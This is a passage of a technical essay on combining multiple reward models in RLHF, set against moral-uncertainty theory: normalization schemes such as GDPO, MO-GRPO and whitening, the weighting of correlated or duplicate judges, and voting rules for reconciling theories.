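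Variance normalization removes real differences in stakes, so it can clearly misrepresent how theories compare. Two versions of utilitarianism might agree about humans, while only the second also counts animals. If the options' effects on humans have a standard deviation of 1 on both theories, and the second theory adds independent effects on animals with a standard deviation of 3, its total standard deviation is about 3.16. After normalization, saving a human life counts for less than a third as much on the second theory as on the first, even though the theories agreed about the value of human lives. Similarly, a safety model that recognizes many kinds of danger would have less influence on judgments about overdoses than one that recognizes only overdoses.

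Someone who accepts this objection can still normalize for the second reason. They can hold that the true comparison exists, but that following it would give too much influence to theories on which nearly every decision has high stakes.

### A response that nobody wants

In the medical example, dividing each member's scores by their standard deviation, after subtracting their average, gives:

| Member | Weight | A (full answer) | B (answer with warnings) | C (refusal) |
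|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.6 | 1.07 | 0.27 | −1.34 |
| V | 0.3 | 0 | 1.22 | −1.22 |
| W | 0.1 | −1.34 | 0.27 | 1.07 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.51 | 0.55 | −1.06 |

The refusal, which won under the plain weighted mean, is now far behind. The answer with warnings wins narrowly and looks like a sensible compromise, because V ranks it first and both U and W rank it second.

Now add a fourth response, D, which confidently recommends a dangerous dose. U scores it at −2, V at −20 and W at −70, so all three rank it last. Normalizing over four responses instead of three changes the weighted sums:

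| Responses | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.51 | 0.55 | −1.06 | – | B |
| A, B, C and D | 0.85 | 0.65 | −0.11 | −1.39 | A |

The full answer (A) now beats the answer with warnings (B), although no member's score for either has changed. V's score of −20 for D, a response no member favored, raises the standard deviation of V's scores from 0.8 to 8.7. This shrinks V's normalized preference for B over A from 1.22 to 0.12, so V has much less influence on the choice between them.

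This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Borda rule violates it too, but not in this case, because adding a response that everyone ranks last raises every other response's total by the same amount.

When the alternatives are samples from a language model, which ones are present depends on chance. Suppose a training method normalizes each member's scores over groups of eight responses. If a group contains three full answers, three answers with warnings and two refusals, B beats A by 0.03. If D replaces one of the refusals, A beats B by 0.22. A model that produces D 5% of the time will include it in about a third of its groups of eight, so the ranking of A and B for the same question would change from one group to another.

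Training also changes which responses are common. Suppose the model gives A and B equally often and never gives D. In large groups, B scores higher than A as long as refusals make up more than about 15% of responses. Training suppresses refusals, and once they fall below that share, A scores higher. A developer who checked the ranking at the start would expect the model to learn to give warnings, but training would eventually push it towards leaving them out.

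### GDPO and MO-GRPO

NVIDIA's *GDPO*, published in January 2026, normalizes over the group in this way. Plain GRPO adds up the rewards first and normalizes the total. GDPO reverses the order:

1. For each reward k and each response y in the group, compute Aₖ(y) = (rₖ(y) − mean of rₖ) / (standard deviation of rₖ), where both statistics cover only the responses to that prompt.
2. Add up the results with the developer's weights: A(y) = Σ wₖAₖ(y).
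3. Subtract the average of A over the whole training batch, which contains many prompts, and divide by its standard deviation over the batch.

The third step keeps the updates from growing as developers add rewards. Without it, training occasionally failed to converge.

The paper's main argument for GDPO is that plain GRPO can lose distinctions between responses, not that one reward can swamp another. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses, one of which fails both tests. Plain GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other response passes one test or both. GDPO gives the same advantages if it passes one test, but doubles them if it passes both. Another of the paper's examples doesn't support this argument, however. If the first reward is 1, 1, 0 for three responses and the second is 0, 0, 1, plain GRPO with equal weights gives all three an advantage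 of zero. GDPO does too, because the normalized rewards cancel exactly.

The experiments compared the two methods on small and medium-sized models:

| Test | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, average accuracy, 1.5B model | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool calls, correct format, 1.5B model | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics, correct answers, 1.5B model | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME mathematics, answers over the length limit, 1.5B model | 10.8% | 6.5% |
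| CodeContests, tests passed, 7B model, two rewards | 63.2% | 65.8% |

Before training, the 1.5B model solved 29.8% of the AIME problems but exceeded the length limit 91.5% of the time. GDPO shortened its answers with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas after GRPO it solved fewer problems than before. On the other four mathematics benchmarks, GDPO raised the model's accuracy above its starting level and ended ahead of GRPO, which also improved on the starting level in three of them. When the coding experiment added a third reward, for programs that run without errors, models trained with the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but the GDPO models produced fewer errors and fewer overlong responses.

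Ichihara and colleagues had proposed almost the same method in 2025 under the name MO-GRPO. It uses the first two steps with equal weights and no batch step. They prove that if K rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, each reward has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, whatever its original spread, which is another form of equal say. Correlated rewards upset this equality, as they also do under GDPO. The correction of Hu and colleagues does not restore equality under GDPO, because it multiplies all the advantages in a batch by the same factor.

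In the translation experiments, MO-GRPO had a higher win rate against the starting model than GRPO did in all five combinations of model and language, by 10.8 to 38.5 percentage points. Puzzlingly, the Qwen model won 88.8% of its comparisons in Japanese even though its scores for accuracy and readability barely changed during training. The judge model's preferences must have depended on something that neither reward measured.

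Other developers report mixed results with GDPO. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, using GDPO to train on both faithfulness and preference improved faithfulness by 10.5%, compared with 6.8% from training on faithfulness alone. Verma (2026) titled the chapter on GDPO in *What Broke & Why* "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed". Equal say can be a drawback when one reward matters most. If correctness is one of five uncorrelated rewards with equal weights, its correlation with the advantage is only 0.45 by the 1/√K formula.

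The effect of response D can also occur in these recipes. *Decomposer*, which uses GDPO to train a model on faithfulness and readability, gives a program that fails to run the same negative score on both. Suppose that score is −1, and three working programs score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for faithfulness and 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for readability. Without the failed program, adjacent scores are 1.22 standard deviations apart on both rewards. With it, they are 0.14 apart on faithfulness and 0.37 apart on readability. The failure accounts for most of the spread in both rewards, so GDPO divides them by nearly the same number, and readability again has more influence than faithfulness, as it would with raw scores.

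### Lost stakes and majority cycles

GDPO first normalizes each member's scores separately for every prompt. Philosophers call this the narrow form of normalization. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give two reasons for rejecting it in favour of the broad form, which uses one scale for all decisions.

Their more important reason is that the narrow form removes information about how much is at stake in each decision. Whether to tell a lie may matter little on a utilitarian theory and a great deal on a Kantian one, but narrow normalization gives both theories the same spread in that decision as in every other. Within-prompt normalization has the same problem. Suppose a safety model's scores differ by 10 points for two answers about overdoses and by 0.01 for two answers about punctuation. Both differences become 2 standard deviations, so the safety model has as much influence on the punctuation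 prompt as on the overdose prompt. GDPO's batch step can't recover the lost information, since it divides the advantages for all prompts in a batch by the same number.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) raises the same objection for a single reward. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 indicate much larger differences in quality than scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, but dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups similar advantages. In a diagnostic run, rewards rose faster and peaked higher without this division.

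The other reason is that the narrow form permits cycles. When there are only two options, normalization reduces each member to a plus for one and a minus for the other. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show this for GRPO with one reward. In a group of two, the advantage depends only on which response scored higher. With several members and GDPO, the result is a majority vote by weight, and majority votes can go in circles. Suppose three members of equal weight rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B:

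| Responses in the group | First member | Second member | Third member | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A | A |
| B and C | B | B | C | B |
| C and A | A | C | C | C |

If each member's scores stayed on one fixed scale, every response would have a single total, and ranking responses by their totals could not produce a cycle.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prove the result with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and regard it as a reason against narrow normalization, though not necessarily a decisive one. In training, a model that mostly gave B would be pushed towards A, then towards C, and then back towards B. Groups of two are also a practical choice. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes two samples per prompt as an efficient way to train. Larger groups don't remove the problem, because whenever a group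 contains only two distinct responses, in whatever numbers, each ensemble member again contributes a plus or a minus of the same size.

Training can still settle when there is a cycle. Vojnovic and Yun relate GRPO with groups of two to Nash learning from human feedback, a method for finding the equilibrium of a game between two policies. With a KL penalty, that game has a unique equilibrium. If three responses formed a symmetrical cycle, the equilibrium would be a mixture of all three. Choosing among them at random might be acceptable for film reviews, but it would be a strange way to answer a question about overdoses.

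### Magnified noise

If a member sees no real difference between the responses to a prompt, normalization stretches whatever small differences remain. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, analyse this with a simple model in which each score is the sum of a response's true quality and some random noise. The divisor is then

√(variance of true quality + variance of noise)

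If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on every prompt, the result depends on how much the responses really differ:

| Standard deviation of true quality | Share of the normalized variance that is noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 80% |

The normalized scores have the same spread for every prompt, so a prompt where most of the variation is noise counts as much as one where nearly all of it is real.

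To test this, Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a Bradley-Terry reward model. Leaving out the division raised its win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative-writing prompts. The division made little difference on mathematics problems, where the reward is exactly 0 or 1. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the error in each prompt's update. For a given amount of noise, this limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so reducing their standard deviation to a tenth raises the limit a hundredfold.

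On a question about punctuation, a safety model's scores may be only noise, while a helpfulness model's scores reflect real differences between responses. If the two models have equal weights in an ensemble, within-prompt normalization gives the noise half the influence on the combined score.

Dropping the division isn't safe either, because one reward can still swamp another. *GDPO* tested GRPO without it on tool calling, with a format reward that ran from 0 to 1 and a correctness reward that ran from −3 to 3. The model got the required format right 0% of the time. Plain GRPO reached 76.3%, probably because when all the responses in a group are equally correct, only the format reward differs, and the division magnifies that difference.

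*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) works out a similar case. The reward there is 2g − 1 + 0.1b, where g is 1 if a response agrees with the group's majority answer and 0 if it doesn't, and b is an auxiliary score between −0.5 and 0.5. The auxiliary term can move the reward by at most 0.05, far too little to outweigh agreement. But if every response agrees with the majority, the advantage becomes

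(b − mean of b) / (standard deviation of b)

A weight of 0.001 would produce the same update as the weight of 0.1. GDPO handles this better because it applies the weights after normalizing each reward. The auxiliary term would then count for a tenth as much as agreement does on prompts where the responses disagree.

### One scale for all prompts

Across-prompt normalization divides each member's scores by the same number on every prompt. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would use the expected variance over all the sets of options that a person might face. For a reward model rₖ, the corresponding divisor is

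sₖ = √(average over prompts of the variance of rₖ among the responses to each prompt)

The variance is taken within each prompt before averaging because Bradley-Terry training lets each prompt's scores shift by an arbitrary constant. Pooling scores across prompts would count differences between these constants as spread. If a member's scores have a standard deviation of 1 within prompts but its constants have a standard deviation of 10, the standard deviation of all its scores together is about 10. Dividing by this would give the member about a tenth of the influence it should have.

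The two forms treat the questions about overdoses and punctuation differently. Suppose half the prompts are of each kind, each prompt has two responses, and a helpfulness model disagrees with the safety model about all of them, always by 2 points:

| Prompt | Raw gap, safety | Raw gap, helpfulness | Within-prompt gaps | Across-prompt gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdoses | 10 | 2 | 2 and 2 | 2.83 and 2 |
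| Punctuation | 0.01 | 2 | 2 and 2 | 0.003 and 2 |

With equal weights, the two models tie on both prompts under the within-prompt form. Under the across-prompt form, the safety model's preference wins on the overdose prompt and the helpfulness model's wins on the punctuation prompt, which is surely what a developer wants. The two models still have equal say overall, because their squared gaps have the same average. A response such as D can also no longer reverse the order of A and B, because it no longer changes the divisor for that prompt.

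The price is that the result depends on the set of prompts. If the share of overdose questions changes, so does the safety model's normalized gap on each of them:

| Share of prompts about overdoses | Safety gap on each | Helpfulness gap on each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.83 | 2 |
| 1% | 20 | 2 |

A developer who adds dangerous questions to the training set to make a model safer would therefore weaken the safety model's influence on each of those questions. Somebody has to decide which set of prompts to use for measuring the spread, and the questions users are likely to ask may differ a lot from those developers train on.

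The spread also depends on the policy that produces the responses. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord discuss a related problem for a person who measures variance using their current beliefs about which options they might face. The exchange rate between two theories would change whenever the person learned something or made a decision. They might even choose an option knowing that they would wish afterwards they had chosen differently. The paper proposes using the person's fundamental prior, the probabilities they start from before any evidence, because it never changes.

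The closest equivalent in RLHF is to measure each member's spread once, on the base model's responses to a fixed set of prompts. This keeps the exchange rate constant, but the members gradually lose equal say as the language model changes. For instance, if responses become uniformly safe, the safety model's scores hardly vary and it loses influence. That may be harmless, or even desirable, because the remaining differences in safety are small. Updating the spread during training would preserve equal say, but the exchange rate would then change with the policy. Plain GRPO already has a changing divisor of this kind. Vojnovic and Yun show that in large groups, the divisor is the reward's standard deviation under the previous policy.

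### What developers gain from the within-prompt form

Despite these faults, developers have good reasons to use the within-prompt form. It is convenient because GRPO already samples a group for every prompt, so the extra step adds almost no computation. Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change MO-GRPO's ranking of responses, so developers can use reward models without knowing their scales. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) adds that the weights, rather than accidental differences in scale, then control the emphasis between rewards. It also credits GDPO's batch step with keeping the advantages at a stable size, so that the usual limit on each update works as intended.

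Within-prompt normalization also prevents fanaticism. In a group of n responses, a member whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 can place two responses at most √(2n) apart, or 5.7 when n is 16. A member with a weight of 0.01 can therefore shift the difference between two responses by at most 0.06, however extreme its raw scores. Across-prompt normalization sets no such limit on a single prompt.

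Within-prompt normalization has another advantage that is specific to reward models. The scale of a Bradley-Terry score depends on how consistently annotators choose, which can vary by subject. If annotators are four times as consistent about medicine as about poetry, the scores for medical answers will spread four times as widely even if the stakes are the same. Within-prompt normalization removes this difference, but across-prompt normalization keeps it. The philosophers' complaint that normalization loses information about stakes therefore applies fully only if a wide spread reflects high stakes.

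MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that the narrow form is easier to use, because a person only has to compare the options at hand. This doesn't change their view, because they want a standard of correct choice, which need not be a practical procedure. Developers do need a procedure, but unlike a person weighing moral theories, they can score many thousands of responses and measure the typical spread of each member's scores directly. The practical case for the within-prompt form is therefore weaker for reward models than for people.

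As a compromise, a developer could greatly increase the small constant that *Decomposer* adds to each standard deviation before dividing. With a constant of 1, the safety model's 10-point gap on overdoses becomes 1.67, while its 0.01-point gap on punctuation stays at about 0.01. But the constant has to suit each member's scale, so the developer would still need to measure each member's typical spread over some set of prompts.

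## Weights, duplicates and correlated members

Normalization determines how much influence a given weight brings, but not how much weight each member should get. A moral theory's weight is a person's credence in it. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether this should be her actual degree of belief or the one she ought to have. Either way, the theories are mutually exclusive and her credences must add up to 1, so she can't give more to one theory without giving less to others.

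Developers often determine how much weight each group of raters gets through decisions they make for other reasons. They usually weight each reward model in an ensemble equally, so a group gains weight if more of the models are trained on its comparisons. When developers instead train one reward model on everyone's comparisons, a group's weight is its share of those comparisons, which depends on how many of its members were hired and how fast they worked. If a contractor finds 900 raters in one country and 100 in another, the first country gets about nine times the weight, even if the second has a larger population.

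### Splitting a theory in two

A version of this problem affects My Favourite Theory, the rule that people should follow whichever moral theory they find most credible. MacAskill and colleagues object that its recommendations depend on how one counts theories. In their example, Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which favours killing, and 40% in a theory that forbids it, so under My Favourite Theory she should kill. She then learns that what she took for utilitarianism is two slightly different theories, and she gives each 30%. Both favour killing, but the theory that forbids it is now the one she finds most credible, so under the rule she should now refrain.

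Maximizing expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem if Sophie divides her credence in utilitarianism between its two versions. Suppose killing is 9 points better than refraining on utilitarianism and 10 points worse on the other theory. The weighted difference is 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 10 = 1.4, and it stays at 1.4 when she splits the 0.6 into 0.3 and 0.3. If she instead gave each of her three theories a third, the difference would rise to 2.67, because utilitarianism would get more total weight from a distinction that has no bearing on the choice.

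Gustafsson and Torpman tried to defend My Favourite Theory with the principle that two theories count as versions of the same one only if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism. The versions differ in a few rare cases, so they count as separate theories. According to all 98, she should distribute a benefit equally, but under My Favourite Theory she should follow utilitarianism and distribute it unequally.

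Gustafsson answers with a dilemma. The objection may depend on the rule that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right, but following that rule can lead people through a cycle of choices and leave them worse off. Or it may depend on the 98 versions belonging together, in which case there is a principled way to group theories and My Favourite Theory can use it. This reply is fair, but someone still has to find that principle.

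### Five seeds for one group

Equal weights create the same problem in an ensemble. Suppose a developer trains five models with different seeds on one group's comparisons and a single model on another group's. If all six models have the same weight, the first group gets five sixths of the total weight. When the first group prefers x by 1 point and the second prefers y by 3, x wins by (5 × 1 − 3) / 6 = 0.33 points. If each group had half the weight, y would win by 1 point.

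Other rules don't avoid this. The median of the six scores always lies within the range of the first group's five. Adding exact copies doesn't change the worst-case score, but seeds have different errors. If those errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below a single seed's score, so the group with more seeds will set the lowest score more often.

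A developer who knows what each model represents can solve the problem as Sophie does, by giving each group a weight and dividing it among the group's seeds. Otherwise, the developer has to infer duplicates from how similar the models are. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) proposes weighting functions that make similar items share weight, for uses such as combining benchmarks. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) extends the idea to any measure of distance. Its main example is a news feed that somebody floods with variations of one claim.

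Their simplest method works like this:

1. Choose a distance r and link any two items that are no further apart than r.
2. Put linked items in the same class if they have exactly the same links to everything else.
3. Give every class the same weight and divide it equally within the class.
4. Repeat this for every r from zero up to the distance at which items count as unrelated, and average the weights.

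Let the distance between two reward models be the share of response pairs they rank differently. Suppose the five seeds differ from each other on 10% of pairs and from the sixth model on 50%. If models count as unrelated once they differ on 50% of pairs, the seeds together get 57% of the weight instead of 83%. If the cutoff is 20%, they get 67%. The result depends on both the cutoff and the measure of distance. Berriaud and colleagues leave the measure open but think people should choose it transparently and agree on it.

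### Nine judges with two votes

Members can also repeat one another without being copies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The right answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. If J judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth

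J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. However many such judges a developer added, they would never be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Using models from different developers helped little, since each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Weighting judges by accuracy raised the panel's score to only 72.2%. Kohli also tried weights based on the correlations, which closed about a fifth of the gap on a test of response preferences but did worse than a simple majority on another test.

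Ambiguous sentences don't explain most of the correlation between the judges' errors. People disagreed about many of the sentences, so an "error" in this experiment can be a reasonable minority reading. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

### The part of the error that averaging keeps

Afrin and Shihab extend this analysis to numerical scores and to what happens when a developer searches for high scores. They treat the judges' errors on a response as a point in space, with one coordinate per judge. The mean error depends only on the point's projection onto the line where all coordinates are equal. For example, if two judges overrate a response by 0.8 and 0.2, they share an error of 0.5 and have individual errors of +0.3 and −0.3. Averaging cancels the individual errors but not the shared one, and the judges'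 disagreement reflects only the individual errors.

If every judge's error has a variance of 1, the two parts also add up to 1:

- variance of the mean's error = 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J
- average disagreement = (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

For five judges, this gives:

| Correlation of errors | Error left in the mean | Disagreement | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
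| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

As the correlation rises, the ensemble looks more unanimous and becomes less reliable.

Afrin and Shihab then consider a developer who picks the response with the highest mean score out of K. If v is the variance of the mean's error and extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve, the chosen response's mean score overstates its quality on average by at most

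√(2v · log K)

apart from any constant that affects all responses to the prompt equally. The chosen response is on average at most twice this amount worse than the best of the K. With five judges, a correlation of 0.5 and 32 responses, the limit on overstatement is 2.04 points. An unlimited number of such judges would lower it only to 1.86, while five independent judges would lower it to 1.18. The guarantee also covers a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay centred on zero and equally well behaved as the search proceeds. Reinforcement learning may violate this, since it moves the language model towards responses that the judges overrate.

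Measuring shared error requires an outside standard of quality. If that standard is noisy, its noise looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. Two standards with independent errors would solve this, because their noise cancels when one compares the errors measured against each. But when Afrin and Shihab used two judge models from different families as standards, the two had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Developers need the standards most on open-ended prompts, because they have no answer key there.

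They also compared aggregation rules on 120 school-mathematics questions. Five judges chose among 32 answers from a tiny language model that was right only 3% of the time:

| Rule | Correct answers selected |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Worst case | 10.8% |
| Uncertainty-penalized | 10.8% |
| Weights based on the covariance of errors | 10.8% |

The difference between 10.0% and 10.8% is one question, and no rule differed reliably from the mean. Using five judges instead of one helped by 2.8 percentage points on average. A second guarantee, which doesn't assume bell-shaped errors, was too loose to be useful in any setting the researchers tried. They estimate that it would need about 100,000 pairs of responses instead of 80.

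### Whitening

Correlation also changes what weights do in reinforcement learning. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, start from rewards that already have a variance of 1, as they do after GDPO's first step. If wₖ is the weight of reward k and ρⱼₖ its correlation with reward j, the covariance of reward k with the weighted sum is

wₖ + Σ wⱼρⱼₖ

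where the sum runs over all the other rewards. Positively correlated rewards therefore raise one another's influence.

Their method, WAS-PO, whitens the rewards before adding them, which means converting them into uncorrelated scores that each stay as close as possible to the original reward. For two rewards with weights a and b and a correlation of ρ, this is equivalent to replacing the weights with

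(a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) ± (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ))

with the plus sign for the first reward and the minus sign for the second.

To see the effect, take three members with equal weights, two of them practically identical and the third independent of both. The last column assumes bell-shaped scores and gives the share of conflicts with the third member that the identical pair wins:

| Method | Weight of each twin | Weight of the pair | Weight of the third member | Conflicts the pair wins |
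|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 1 | 2 | 1 | 70% |
| Whitening | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 | 61% |
| Counting the pair once | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Whitening removes only part of the double counting. It gives each member an equal share of the total's variance, so the pair still has two of the three shares. The last row shows the result of choosing weights that give every member the same covariance with the sum. Olaleye and colleagues mention this as one possible meaning of equal weights but don't pursue it.

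Unequal weights cause a worse problem. If two rewards have weights of 1 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.98, the formula changes the weights to 2.94 and −2.01, so training pushes the second reward down. The smaller weight becomes negative whenever the correlation exceeds 2ab / (a² + b²), where a and b are the original weights. For 1 and 0.3, that threshold is 0.55. This happened in an experiment on mathematics, where the second reward was for presenting a correct answer in the right format. The format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training because the model learned to give correct answers in the wrong format.

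In the main experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools:

| Number of rewards | Training reward, GDPO | Training reward, WAS-PO | Accuracy on new prompts, GDPO | Accuracy on new prompts, WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

With three or four rewards, WAS-PO reached a higher training reward in all ten pairs of runs but was no more accurate on new prompts. WAS-PO also normalizes over the whole batch instead of each prompt, and the experiments with three or four rewards don't separate the effect of this change from that of whitening. None of the experiments used learned reward models. Olaleye and colleagues advise developers to merge near-duplicate rewards or leave them unwhitened, and to whiten a safety reward only if they prevent its weight from becoming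 negative.

### Repeated evidence and people who agree

If members estimate the same quality, there is a good case for discounting correlated ones, just as two newspapers that reprint the same agency report count as one source. But the discount should depend on the correlation between the members' errors, whereas whitening uses the correlation between their scores. Good judges have correlated scores because they recognize the same good responses.

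Suppose two judges each report the true quality, which has a variance of 1, plus an independent error with a variance of 0.25. Their scores have a correlation of 0.8 even though their errors are uncorrelated. A third member produces pure noise. After normalization, the sum of the three scores has a correlation of 0.83 with the true quality. Whitening lowers this to 0.77 because it reduces the weight of the two good judges but not that of the noise.

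Discounting moral theories because they agree would be a mistake. If Sophie has 30% credence in each of two theories that favour killing, she is 60% confident that one of them is right, and adding the two credences counts nothing twice. A method that counted the pair once, at 30%, would follow the opposing 40% theory instead, repeating the fault of My Favourite Theory.

The same is true of groups of people. Suppose an ensemble represents three groups of equal size, two of which want the same things. If we count those two as one, the third group gets half the influence, so each of its members has as much influence as two people in the other groups. If 99 groups out of 100 agreed, the remaining group would still get half. People in the majority would lose influence only because others share their view.

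Two groups that agree don't always represent more people than one group does. The same workers may label under two contractors' names, or both groups may follow the same instructions about what to prefer. A developer can't distinguish these cases from real agreement by looking at the scores alone, and has to find out where the labels came from. If two identical members represent different people, the developer can merge them and add their weights. If they repeat the same people's judgments or the same evidence, the merged member should get the weight of only one of them.

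### Weights that change with the situation

Szabo and Modgil question whether weights should be fixed. They treat credences as the shares of the population that favour each moral theory. Surveys usually measure these shares with dilemmas that leave out practical details. In their example of the robot in the burning hospital, 60% of people favour utilitarianism and 40% deontology, but the utilitarian estimate for the insulin is unreliable.

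They therefore multiply each theory's credence by a reliability factor between 0 and 1, separately for each option, and rescale the results to add up to 1. If utilitarianism's reliability for the insulin is 0.1 and deontology's is 1, the credences change from 60% and 40% to 13% and 87%. A more cautious version takes the smaller of the credence and the reliability factor instead of their product, which gives 20% and 80% after rescaling. Both theories are fully reliable for saving the patient, so the credences for that option stay at 60% and 40%.

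With the cautious version, the scores are:

| | Save the insulin | Save the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Deontology | 0 | 3 |
| Weighted mean, original credences | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Weighted mean, adjusted credences | 0.2 | 1.2 |

In this example, the robot saves the patient with or without the adjustment. Szabo and Modgil test the proposal with proofs rather than an experiment, chiefly a proof that it can violate unanimity. In their second example, the insulin scores 1 and the patient 0 under one theory, and they score 4 and 3 under another. The insulin scores higher under both theories, but after adjustment the patient scores 2.61 and the insulin 2.2.

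This reversal depends on the theories' zero points. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores makes the insulin win by 1 to 0, although neither theory's preference has changed. Such a constant cancels out only when the weights are the same for every option, so the method needs comparable levels as well as comparable units. Reward models trained on comparisons have no fixed zero, so weighting them separately for each response could give arbitrary results.

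A developer can avoid both problems by letting the weights depend on the prompt but not on the response. For instance, a reward model trained by doctors could get more weight on every answer to a medical question. The constants then cancel, and the weighted mean respects unanimity on each prompt. The sizes of rater groups don't change from one prompt to the next, but a developer might still give patients extra weight on questions about their treatment. The developer would then be deciding who should have a say, which can't be settled by measuring reliability.

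## Voting, bargaining and protecting the worst-off group

A weighted mean needs an exchange rate between the members' scores, however well a developer chooses the weights. Several rules try to avoid this by letting the members vote or bargain, or by protecting whichever group is worst off. In the medical example, the model should answer in full, answer with warnings, or refuse, depending on the rule.

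### Votes with a budget

Ecoffet and Lehman designed two rules for moral theories whose scores share no scale. In the first, Nash voting, each theory is represented by a separate learning agent, and all agents have the same budget of votes. At every step, each agent casts votes of any size for or against each action, and these are deducted from its budget. The system multiplies the votes by the theories' credences and takes the action with the highest total. Multiplying a theory's scores by ten leaves its budget unchanged, so the theory gains no influence.

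They scale votes rather than budgets by credence, because scaling budgets can make the result depend on how one counts theories. Suppose each theory's budget equals its credence, and a vote of strength v uses v² of the budget. Utilitarianism, with 60% credence, can cast a vote of strength √0.6 ≈ 0.77, and a deontological theory with 40% can cast one of 0.63. If the deontological theory is split into two versions with 20% each, they can cast votes of 0.45 each, or 0.89 together, and outvote utilitarianism.

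The experiments used small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A trolley is heading for X people (from 1 to 10), and the agent can divert it towards one bystander. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, and the deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won, however large X was. With only one decision to make, each theory used its whole voting budget even if it had little at stake. When an episode contained two dilemmas and the stakes of the second were unknown at first, the theories saved votes for the second, and the result depended on the stakes.

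A second dilemma has an obvious compromise:

| Theory | Push a large man in front of the trolley | Divert it towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is close to the best option on both theories when X is large. Nash voting almost never chose this compromise, because the agent representing the theory with more credence could impose its preferred option. It chose the compromise occasionally when the agents trained without knowing which theory they would face.

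The second rule, variance voting, forces each theory to vote in proportion to its scores. In a sequence of decisions, an action's score must include what happens later. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total choiceworthiness that theory i expects if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows the compromise policy. The rule picks the action with the highest

Σ (credence in theory i) × (Qᵢ(s, a) − average of Qᵢ over the actions in s) / σᵢ

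where σᵢ² is the variance of Qᵢ across actions, averaged over the situations the agent meets. This is the across-prompt form of variance normalization. Ecoffet and Lehman derive it from Nash voting by assuming quadratic costs, a fixed sequence of situations and votes that must represent the theory's scores.

The agent's choices can depend on whether Qᵢ assumes the compromise policy. In a third dilemma, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the large man. If the utilitarian theory's Qᵢ is computed as though that theory will also control the next step, the theory votes too strongly for the lie and then loses the vote on pushing. The agent lies and saves nobody, which is worse than doing nothing under the deontological theory and no better under the utilitarian one.

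Variance voting responded to the stakes and found the compromise, but adding an option the agent never chose could change its decision. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. In many cases, its presence switched the agent from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Nash voting was unaffected. If we treat the first dilemma as a single choice, with X spread evenly between 1 and 10, then diverting the trolley when X is 10 requires at least 37% credence in utilitarianism under variance voting without the doomsday action and 78% with it. The −300 accounts for most of the utilitarian theory's spread, so normalizing shrinks the differences between its other scores. Measuring the spread across all situations doesn't help here, since the action was available in every episode.

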